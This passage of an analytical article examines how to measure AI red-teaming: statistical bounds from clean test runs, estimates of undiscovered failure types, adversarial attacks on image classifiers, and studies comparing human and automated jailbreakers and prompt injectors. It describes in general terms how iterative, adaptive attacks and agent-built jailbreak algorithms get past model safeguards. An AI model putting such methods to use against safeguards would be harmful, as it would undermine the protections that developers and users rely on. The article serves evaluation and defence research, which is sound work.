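| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts. Suites of this size are adequate for finding common failures but nearly useless for finding ones that happen once in 10,000 uses.

Kaur, who works for the security company APIsec, thinks critics have been too dismissive of clean results. If the choice is between a failure rate of 1% and one of 0.5%, a clean run on 520 prompts favours the lower rate by almost 14 to 1, which Kaur calls stronger evidence than a single failure. This is correct but less surprising than it sounds, because one failure in 520 also favours the lower rate, by about 7 to 1. A model with a 1% rate would fail about five times on average. If the choice is between 0.1% and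 0.05%, a clean run favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1 and one failure favours the higher by 1.5 to 1, so neither result is strong evidence for either rate.

Most real tests also provide less evidence than these figures suggest, because test sets often contain families of similar prompts, and a model that refuses one prompt in a family will probably refuse the others. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 between results within a family, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones.

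The bound also applies only to the kind of prompt that the test sampled. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The benchmark prompts may be closer than those queries to what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue more generally that an attack success rate estimates something only relative to stated goals, conditions and success criteria. A craft tester's 300 failed attempts are not a random sample from any defined population, so the rule of three gives no bound.

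### When each attempt depends on the last

Craft testers rarely make independent attempts, because they read each answer before they write the next prompt. This is also why they can find rare failures quickly.

Suppose a model fails only when a request has the right genre, tone and length, and there are ten options for each. One combination in 1,000 works, so a tester who guesses at random needs 1,000 attempts on average. Now suppose the refusal becomes noticeably milder whenever one of the three is right. The tester can then find the genre, tone and length one at a time, in at most ten attempts each, or 30 in total. NVIDIA's article describes roughly this situation, in which testers keep trying because they sense that the model is about to comply. If every refusal reads the same, the tester can't tell which choices were right and has to go back to guessing.

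In the example with informative refusals, the last attempt is much more likely to succeed than the first, so there is no single p to put into the formula. A failed search is also hard to interpret. Thirty failed attempts rule out all 1,000 combinations if the tester read every refusal correctly, but if the tester misjudged the genre at the start, all the later attempts used the wrong genre and rule out very little.

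Kaur's solution is to count the whole campaign as one trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last answer, has run one trial, and a second trial needs a fresh start, with another tester or at least no shared notes. A single trial can still provide strong evidence. In Kaur's invented example, a campaign finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so if it finds none, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. A fixed list of prompts, each of which triggers a failure once in 1,000 times on an unsafe model and half as often on an acceptable one, would need about 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence. But if the campaign also finds a failure in 85% of acceptable models, finding none raises the odds only 1.5 times, so a high attack success rate alone doesn't make a test informative.

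To use this method, an organisation has to know how often its testers succeed against a model that has the weakness and against one that doesn't. Measuring the first rate requires a model with a known flaw. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers break them. The second rate is harder to measure because the organisation has to be confident that some model is acceptable. Testers don't have to explain their methods for either rate to be measured, so someone who works entirely by intuition can still have a measured track record, as long as somebody counts the failures.

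### Coverage without a complete list

In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) say that red teamers use "coverage" to mean a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface". They also say that the field lacks a coherent theoretical foundation, and coverage is a good example of the problem. Expressing coverage as a percentage requires a denominator. For an ordinary program, this can be the number of statements in its source code, and a tool can count how many of them ran during a test.

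Language has no such list. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be 10²⁰ prompts, and a program testing a million per second would need about three million years to try them all. A list of possible harms is much shorter, but like the taxonomies dataset builders use, it can leave out risks.

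Even full coverage of such a list can be shallow. A tester who has filled every cell of the spreadsheet from the interviews may have tried each cell only once. If the model fails 1% of the time in a cell, a single attempt will miss the failure 99 times out of 100. A coverage figure should therefore come with the number of attempts per type as well as the list of types. The choice of list also matters. Kennedy and colleagues cite the criticism that popular lists of risks are too general to apply directly to a system used in a particular place, with its own norms and ways of speaking.

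Testers can measure coverage by counting types or by weighting them by how often they occur. A tester who has examined nine out of ten types of request has covered 90% of the types, but only half of the use if the tenth type makes up half of what users send. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which is about machine learning systems that interpret sensor data, weights types by frequency and also includes conditions that appeared in the data too few times to support a reliable result.

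### Estimating the types nobody has found

How often a tester finds the same types of failure gives some indication of how many types remain undiscovered. If the same few types keep turning up, there are probably not many more within easy reach, but if nearly every failure is of a new type, there probably are. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts how Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed an estimate based on this idea while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher.

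Suppose a tester has found 200 failures, and 30 of them are the only one of their type. The Good-Turing estimate is 30/200, so about 15% of further failures found should be of new types. This is because any of the 200 could have been found last, and it would then have been of a new type only if none of the other 199 shared its type, which is true of exactly 30 of them.

The 15% is a share of future finds, and those finds could all belong to one common type that the tester missed or to hundreds of rare ones. A related formula, Chao1, estimates the number of missing types from how many types were seen once and how many were seen twice. If 15 types had been seen twice, along with the 30 seen once, it would give about 30² / (2 × 15) = 30 missing types, which statisticians treat as a lower bound. Neither formula measures how harmful the missing types are.

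A sample of 200 is also small. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the error is below 36 percentage points for 200 independent samples and below 3.6 points for 20,000. The guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution of types, so the actual error is usually much smaller.

Ecologists already used these estimates to work out how many species a survey had missed. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied them to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds many generated inputs to other software. Böhme treated each path through the code as a species, which makes the method useful even when the fuzzer has found no bugs. If any input that triggers a bug would also belong to a new species, the chance that the next input belongs to a new species is an upper limit on the chance that it triggers a new bug.

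In one example, a fuzzer attacked a widely used image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had seen 447 paths exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours, the chance was eight in ten million. The fuzzer ran for a week, found an estimated 99.7% of the paths it could reach, and never crashed the library. Böhme points out that these claims hold only for inputs this fuzzer could generate from its starting files. Someone who wanted a similar limit for a chatbot would have to sort its answers so that every harmful answer counted as a new type, and it isn't obvious how to do that.

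### How craft testing breaks the estimate

Craft testing violates two assumptions of the Good-Turing estimate. The first is that each find is an independent draw from the same unchanging source, and the second is that the tester sorts finds into types by a consistent rule.

After a success, a tester may try 20 variations of the same trick. This adds many finds of a familiar type, which lowers the share of finds whose type has been seen only once and makes the search look more complete than it is. Another tester may move on as soon as a trick works. Nearly all of that tester's finds will be of types seen once, so the estimate will be close to 100% even if few types are left. The developer may also be fixing weaknesses during the testing, so that last month's finds and this month's come from different models.

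The estimate can range from 0% to 100% depending on the rule for sorting finds into types. If the tester in the example counts every distinct wording as its own type, all 200 finds may be unique, which gives an estimate of 100%. If the tester uses only the five broad families of technique from the interview study, each family has probably turned up many times, which gives an estimate of 0%. Both figures could be right because they measure different things, but readers can't interpret either one without knowing the sorting rule.

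Research on fuzzing shows that adapting a test to earlier results can distort estimates of risk, even when a program keeps perfect records. Many fuzzers save inputs that reach new code and build later inputs from them. Böhme's early results for such a fuzzer were encouraging, but *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimates substantially understate the remaining risk, because the chance of finding a given bug rises as the fuzzer saves more inputs. An engineer who relied on those estimates might stop the test when it still needed to run orders of magnitude longer.

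Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an error in the other direction. In their invented example, the 100th run of a program enters a long, rarely used section of code, and the number of code elements seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing 1,021 by the 100 runs gives an estimated "probability" of more than 10. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such element, which gives 3 in 100. A long conversation with a chatbot could cause the same problem if it exposed a dozen related failures at once. Their correction also helped with adaptive fuzzers, but its estimates were still too high by one to two orders of magnitude on average. An older method for adaptive fuzzers gave estimates at least two orders of magnitude too low on all eight programs they tested.

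Language models are easier to study this way when every query is the same and the answers are easy to check. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) asked models 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems. They checked the names against reference sites and counted two names as one theorem if they led to the same page. ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o (868 against 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 against 1,189). A model probably avoids repeating itself within a list of 20, so the answers are not fully independent. Red teamers would find this method even harder to apply, because no reference site lists every type of failure.

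*Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) applies several such estimators to the meanings of sampled answers. In its worked example, 21 meanings, each with a probability of 1%, had not yet appeared. Chao1 and a similar estimator overestimated how many new meanings further sampling would reveal. The estimates depend on the formula used, even when the true number is known.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

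The methods so far treat all failed attempts alike, but one refused request may have a one in a million chance of success and another a one in 100 chance. A tester who can measure the difference learns something even from requests that have never succeeded. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such measurements to forecast failures in a large deployment from a small test. They relied on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

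Jones and colleagues measured each test request's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They took the ten highest probabilities and converted each one, p, to a score, −log(−log p). For many distributions, the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. They fitted a line to the ten points and extended it to requests too rare to appear in the test.

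For example, suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent halved when the number of requests grew tenfold. If it keeps halving, the worst request in 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻², and the worst in 100,000 will produce the failure 10% of the time. A test with 1,000 requests would probably have shown no failures.

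Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of as many as 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large.

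Most of these forecasts were about the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated without generating any answers. But a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled answers repeatedly and looked for a key term anywhere in each one. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

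Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of any harmful answer rather than the probability of the fixed sentence. They split their 7,725 reworded requests at random, and the forecasts from 30% of them matched the risk in the other 70% well. But most requests in the larger group were rewordings of questions that also appeared in the smaller one, so this was an easier test than forecasting the risk from new users' questions.

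Jones and colleagues made forecasts for deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, whereas users send commercial models billions of queries. The method fits a line to only ten points, so a few unusual requests can change the slope of the line. It also assumes that future requests will come from the same source as the test requests. That may be roughly true of ordinary users, but not of an attacker who reads the refusals and adapts, or who invents a new class of jailbreak. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt, and they say that real ones may.

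Testers can also search for failures directly, for instance by optimising prompts. Two objections are that such a search can miss failures by looking in the wrong place, and that it can find ones too rare ever to come up in practice. The second objection is reasonable for accidents but weaker for attacks, because a failure that would almost never happen by chance can happen every time once somebody knows how to cause it.

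## How attacks on image classifiers were standardised

Attackers can also cause rare failures at will in image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows, such as a cat or a lorry. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but the classifier mislabels it. Designing such attacks began as an expert craft, and around 2020 researchers turned part of it into a standard procedure.

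### Finding adversarial examples

An image from CIFAR-10, a widely used test set, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Under a common rule, the attacker can change every number by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. Suppose, for simplicity, that the classifier's score for "cat" is a weighted sum of these numbers and that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one number by the full 3% moves the score by only 0.0003. Changing all of them in random directions typically moves it by about 0.02, because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who knows the sign of every weight can choose changes that all raise the score or all lower it, moving it by almost 1.

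Real classifiers are more complicated than a weighted sum, but the gradient provides similar information. For each number in the image, it gives how much a tiny increase would raise the loss, which measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss, and the attacker then changes only the image to raise it. In projected gradient descent (PGD), the most popular method, the attacker moves every number a small step in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats this, often 100 times or more. Computing the gradient directly requires white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model.

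Researchers measure a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly whatever permitted change the attacker makes. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so papers report the accuracy that remains after the attacks their authors tried. A better attack can only lower that figure, so a high score may just mean that the attack was weak.

### Why published defences kept failing

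In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on spoiling the gradient, which stops the usual attack but leaves the adversarial examples in place. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly. They could not lower the claimed accuracy of the other two. Both used adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples until it labels them correctly.

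A defence called thermometer encoding shows how the gradient can mislead a tester. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, like the marks on a thermometer. The digits jump from 0 to 1, so the attacker gets no useful gradient. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues ran the real defence forwards but used a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, lower than the roughly 50% that adversarial training kept on its own.

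In the original results, adversarial examples made for a different model had lowered the accuracy to 67%, further than the white-box attack had. This was already a warning sign, because an attacker who knows more should never do worse. Athalye and colleagues compiled a checklist of such signs. Testers should also be suspicious if random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses, or if an attacker who may change the image without limit still fails on some images. The checklist was an early step towards a written procedure, but a tester who noticed a warning sign still had to work out what was wrong.

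By 2020, nearly all new defences came with a test against adaptive attacks, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose 13 defences from leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and broke all of them. Most were no more robust than a baseline model. The original testers had often reused an attack that someone else had adapted to an earlier defence, so it was in effect a static attack against the new one.

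Tramèr and colleagues suspected that attack papers were partly to blame, because they usually presented the successful attack without explaining how it was found or what else had failed. The published sapphire measurements had likewise left out how long to make the thread. Tramèr and colleagues therefore described their work on each defence in the order they did it, from first reading the paper, through their hypotheses and experiments, to the attack that worked, "without retroactively drawing conclusions" about how they wished they had found the flaw. They also released their code.

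The experts needed only techniques that were already in the literature, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Their skill lay in deciding which part of a defence mattered and what the attack should maximise. They identified six recurring themes, such as attacking the whole defence at once, but according to their table, none applied to more than seven of the 13 defences.

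Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that no single fixed attack would have broken all 13 defences they studied. Their results don't rule out a program that analyses each defence and designs an attack for it, though nobody could build one in 2020.

### AutoAttack

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) drew a different lesson from the same broken defences. They noticed that even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines got their evaluations wrong, and blamed the lack of a test that worked without tuning. They built AutoAttack, which runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every model.

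Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically. A tester using ordinary PGD has to pick one, and a bad choice makes the defence look stronger than it is. The automatic versions start with large steps and check progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step size and continue from the best image so far.

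The two versions maximise different losses. With the usual loss, a very confident classifier can produce a gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein showed this on one defended model by dividing all its scores by a constant, which made PGD much more effective without changing any of the model's decisions. They therefore added a loss that stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by the same factor.

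The third attack looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use the gradient and works by random trial and error, with a fixed limit of 5,000 queries. An image counts as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeds on it.

Combining different attacks matters because each can fail badly on its own. One defended model kept 89% accuracy against PGD with the usual loss but 0% against PGD with the new loss. Even the most reliable of the four attacks was up to 12 percentage points worse than the best attack on some models.

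Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models. For 48 of them, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. One model's accuracy fell from a reported 64% to zero. For the 49th model, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of the published figure, which had required far more computation. A modified version of AutoAttack also lowered the figures for all nine randomised models they tried.

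Most of the original testers had been careless or unlucky, so these results are strong evidence that a fixed procedure can beat an expert of that kind, but they don't show that it can beat a good one. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as a "minimal test" for new defences.

### The leaderboard and its exceptions

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used AutoAttack to build RobustBench, a public leaderboard that soon held more than 120 evaluations. They run the attacks themselves instead of relying on figures from each defence's inventors. An earlier site, RobustML, had relied entirely on volunteers to submit adaptive attacks, and too few did. RobustBench also accepts adaptive attacks, but every entry gets the standard test first. The leaderboard shows the AutoAttack result next to the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved against the defence, partly because Croce and colleagues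 worried that people would design defences to beat AutoAttack in particular.

The early entry known to have been misjudged was a defence called k-winners-take-all, one of the 13 that Tramèr and colleagues broke. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the gradient is of little use to an attacker. Its inventors reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, and Croce and colleagues reached 7.4% by running Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one.

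They noticed the problem because Square Attack, which doesn't use the gradient, had done much better than the attacks that do. The 2018 checklist lists this as a warning sign. They then made AutoAttack print a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. This automated a check that had relied on an expert's suspicion, but someone still has to design a better attack after the warning appears.

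Croce and colleagues also exclude three kinds of defence from the leaderboard: classifiers that have zero gradients, use randomness, or solve an optimisation problem each time they label an image. These closely match the ways of spoiling the gradient that Athalye and colleagues had described, and they include thermometer encoding. The standard test is therefore reliable partly because the leaderboard excludes defences that the test handles badly, which still take an expert a good deal of time to test.

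The leaderboard made progress visible among the defences it accepts. AutoAttack gives an influential adversarially trained model from 2018 a robust accuracy of 44% on CIFAR-10, below several later defences but above some whose inventors had claimed to improve on it. The leader in 2021 reached 66.6% with extra training data, and *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a 2023 model at 70.7%. *Auto-ART* also describes a program that automates more of the 2018 checklist by checking for spoiled gradients before it attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) had already automated the choice of which attacks to combine.

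According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench is still the most widely used benchmark of its kind, but it lists no ordinary models for comparison, which makes it easy to overlook that robust models still make noticeably more mistakes on unaltered images. People also change the standard test to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports results on a quarter of the test images and without one of the four attacks, and its scores are about 0.5% higher than on the leaderboard. Its comparisons between models are still fair because every model was tested the same way, but comparing its scores with the leaderboard's would be misleading.

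### AI agents as attackers

An AI agent that can read a defence's code and write its own attack might supply the expertise that AutoAttack lacks. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* with 51 implementations of published defences. They found 211 suitable papers with public code but could run the code from only 46, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. For comparison, they added 24 defences from a self-study course. Experts had rewritten these defences to make them easy to analyse.

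The agent had to alter 1,000 images so that the classifier's accuracy fell below half of what it was on unaltered images. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that followed four steps a human expert would take: run the defence, get a usable gradient from it, try a single step along the gradient, and extend this to a full attack. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed the first step for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11, or about one in five.

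Some agents still failed because they computed a gradient that was useless for the attack and never found the cause. Athalye and colleagues had described this problem seven years earlier. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the software library TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in it. Giving an agent the paper that explained how to break a defence did not help much.

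In the version presented at a conference that July, Carlini and colleagues reported that their best combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the course exercises. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, compared with 13% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two did about equally well on the exercises, which had tidier code, so testing on those alone would have missed most of the improvement.

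The figure of 37% may understate the agents' skill, because some of the other 63% of defences may work. The adversarially trained model from 2018 keeps slightly more than half of its ordinary accuracy under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack would not have broken it by this rule either. The models behind the agents are also old by late-2026 standards, and current ones would probably do much better.

*Claudini* (2026) describes agents that went further in a related task, inventing new attack algorithms for language models whose weights they could inspect. The agents proposed a method, tested it under a fixed computing budget and built on the results, all without human intervention. Their algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing ones at jailbreaking and prompt injection. However, the agents did significantly worse when they started without a library of methods that people had already published.

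### What carries over to language models

Static tests fail in almost the same way for defences against prompt injection. *AutoDojo* (2026) evaluated ten such defences, most of which had previously been tested only on fixed, handwritten attacks. On an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, five of the ten stopped almost all fixed attacks, but an automated attack that adapted to the defence succeeded against four of those five. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) lets an attacker query a defended web agent for up to ten rounds and refine the attack after each. It describes such testing of web agents as still limited.

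The method behind AutoAttack carries over less well to language models. It relies on small changes to an image, such as raising a colour value by 1%, and no word lies 1% of the way from "please" to "now". The gradient of a language model may point towards a change that doesn't correspond to any text, so an attacker has to swap whole tokens and check whether each swap helped. Testers of commercial chatbots also usually can't compute the gradient.

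People are also better at devising attacks in language than in pixels. They can think of a cover story or a more innocent way to ask, but they can't look at 3,072 colour values and sense how to change each one. This helps explain why expert humans often beat gradient methods when researchers tested 12 published defences for language models in 2025. Gradient attacks on text tend to produce gibberish, whereas a person can change the whole approach after reading one refusal.

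Jailbreak tests are also harder to standardise. For images, the limit of 8/255 defines exactly which changes are allowed, and a program can check whether an attack succeeded by comparing two labels. A jailbreak can be any text, and someone has to judge whether the answer is harmful. Most chatbots would not qualify for a leaderboard with RobustBench's rules, because they use random sampling to generate their answers.

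## Human and automated testers compared

Programs have long been better than people at attacking image classifiers. For language models, the largest studies disagree about which is better.

### The Crucible logs

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), Mulla, Dawson and colleagues analysed 400 days of logs from Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking AI systems. In a typical challenge, a chatbot is instructed not to reveal a secret string it holds. The site can check automatically whether a user has solved the challenge, leaving little room for lenient judging. Users can type into a chat window or write a program to send the requests, and the site supplies example code.

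From February 2024 to March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges. Only 2% of the attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried. They solved 69.5% when they used a program for at least part of the work and 47.6% when they worked entirely by hand. Choosing easier challenges doesn't explain the difference, because the solve rate was higher with a program in 25 of the 30 challenges, though in some of these only one or two people had used one.

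Mulla and colleagues had to infer from the logs who was using a program. They split each user's attempts into sessions wherever there was a gap of more than five minutes. They counted sessions with more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 in a minute, as automated, and those with ten or fewer requests as manual. They then trained a classifier to label the less obvious sessions, and it relied most on the number of requests. Two language models then read the sessions that the classifier had rated as likely to be automated.

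The label "automated" therefore partly means "made many attempts", and more attempts raise the chance of success whoever makes them. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. The automated figure doesn't fit the rest of their data, since their 868 automated sessions would contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice as many as the whole dataset. If the manual average is right, the automated sessions averaged about 72 attempts. Even that difference could produce a large gap in success. If two equally skilled testers each have a 2% chance of success per attempt, one who makes eight attempts has a 15% chance of solving the challenge, and one who makes 72 has a 77% chance.

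In one automated session, a program tried 614 variations of a request to a chatbot connected to a database, and only the last one worked. Mulla and colleagues think a person would have given up after a few dozen. Being able to make that many attempts is an advantage when testing a product, but it doesn't mean the program's attempts were better than a person's.

Users also chose their own method. People who can write an attack program probably know more about computers than the average visitor and may be more determined, which would make programs look more effective than they are. But people also tend to write a program after failing to solve a challenge by hand, which would make programs look less effective. This may be why users who combined manual and automated sessions solved 63.1% of their challenges, compared with 76.9% for those who used programs alone. Anyone who succeeded quickly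 by hand had no need to combine the two. Mulla and colleagues still recommend the combination, which may be good advice, but their figures don't support it.

Manual solutions were often faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues call this 5.2 times faster, although the medians differ by a factor of nearly eight. They acknowledge that nobody writes a program for a challenge that takes five minutes by hand, so the manual solutions include most of those for easy challenges.

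The logs are weaker evidence about which tasks suit which kind of tester. Mulla and colleagues conclude that programs excel at systematic exploration and people at creative reasoning. But in their timings, people were 13 minutes faster on the systematic exploration challenges, while programs were 12 minutes faster on challenges that connected the model to other software. They also report that programs solved the database challenge twice as fast as people, although their table lists no manual solution to it.

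Many of the targets ran on GPT-3.5, which was already old in 2024. The researchers work for Dreadnode, the company that built Crucible, so they have a commercial interest in AI red teaming, though they disclose most of the selection problems.

### Conversations and single prompts

An earlier study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), found that people did far better than automated attacks. Experienced red teamers attacked a small Llama 3 model protected by different defences. For each of 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, up to three people worked separately, each spending at most 30 minutes. The researchers also ran six automated attacks. The table gives the share of requests for which the human and automated attacks got a harmful answer from the model under the three defences whose code was public.

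| Defence | People | Best single program | All six programs combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |

A fourth defence, CYGNET, had stopped every automated attack in its developers' own tests, but people got past it for 70.4% of the requests. CYGNET was safer than RR against automated attacks but easier for people to break. The automated figures for CYGNET come from a different set-up, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to rank defences by automated attacks alone.

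Persistence can't explain these results, because GCG, one of the six automated attacks, normally evaluates about 256,000 candidates to produce one short string of text, while the people needed 13 to 17 minutes on average for a successful jailbreak. But the people could hold a conversation, which was an important advantage. About 92% of their successful attacks on these requests took more than one message, and the programs could send only one. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the figures directly, since some of the programs could inspect the model's weights and the people cost orders of magnitude more.

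Programs soon learned to converse too. *AutoAdv* (2025) describes one that succeeded 86% of the time within five turns, compared with 35% for single prompts. But five turns also give the program five chances to succeed. If every request had the same 35% chance on each attempt, five independent attempts would succeed 88% of the time, even without a conversation. Real requests differ in difficulty, so independent attempts would do somewhat worse. *MT-JailBench* (2026) cautions more generally that one multi-turn method may beat another because of better prompts, better decisions about when to retry or change direction, or just a larger search budget.

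Two other studies seem to disagree about whether conversation helps an attack, but they made different comparisons. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that attacks succeed more often as the number of turns grows. It compared conversations with single prompts that another program had written for the same harmful goals, so the quality of the prompts differed as well as the number of turns. *M2S* (2025) started from finished jailbreak conversations and reports that they work about as well, and sometimes better, when rewritten as single prompts. Both results make sense if testers need a conversation to find out what works but can often deliver the attack in one message once they know.

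### Twelve defences and a prize competition

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025; USENIX Security 2026), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the inventors had used fixed lists of attacks or generic attack programs with small budgets. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For example, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against a model trained to ignore injected instructions, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

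All of these human and automated attacks work by trying something, scoring it and building on the best results. In one automated version, a language model rewrites earlier attempts after seeing how the target answered, and a second model scores each result from 1 to 10. The program keeps good attempts of several different kinds so that it doesn't get stuck on one trick. Nasr and colleagues avoided scoring attempts only as successes or failures because the program would then have been guessing at random, like a human tester working by trial and error who gets identical refusals.

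The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text that an AI agent would come across during a task such as reading email or planning a trip, and watched what the agent did. Each scenario had at least one successful participant, while a standard fixed attack succeeded in none. The researchers could compare people with the search program in 29 scenarios. People collectively succeeded in all of them, and the program succeeded in 20 (69%).

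Nasr and colleagues explain in an appendix why this comparison is difficult. The human participants ranged from experts to beginners, and the group was counted as successful if any one of them succeeded. If 100 people each have a 5% chance of breaking a defence, at least one will succeed 99% of the time. The program ran only once per scenario, with up to 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues expect it would have done much better with several fresh starts, because its results varied a lot from run to run.

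Comparing the program with individuals gives a closer result. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the program beat the other two people. These three were probably more committed than most, so the program may well have been better than a typical participant.

People write slowly and get tired, while a program can send hundreds of variations. Comparing success per attempt therefore favours people, while comparing it per hour favours programs. People also divided their time unevenly between scenarios. The scoring rewarded short attacks, so many people kept submitting new versions after they had succeeded.

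All this makes the participants' success rates hard to interpret. One defence, Spotlighting, marks which parts of the input the model should trust. On four of the six models in that challenge, people succeeded more often with Spotlighting on than off. A more likely explanation than the defence backfiring is that different people attacked the two versions, or that they had practised on one before trying the other.

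Programs have a different weakness, because they optimise whatever score they are given. In one experiment, a program learned to repeat a string many times because this made the target more likely to echo it. This raised the score but showed almost nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand, so even the automated results depended on human judgment.

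### What the large competitions found

The company Gray Swan has run much larger competitions with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long event in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents based on 22 models to break their rules, and succeeded more than 62,000 times. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later event in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. To succeed in the later event, an attack usually also had to leave no sign in the agent's final answer. Participants successfully attacked every model in both competitions.

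In each case, about 3% of the attempts succeeded. The prize money came to less than $5 per success, which is cheap, although many successes were near-copies of one another and most of the labour was unpaid.

The later competition's success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most models, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. This growth may not reflect new kinds of failure, because Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so an old attack with one word changed counted again.

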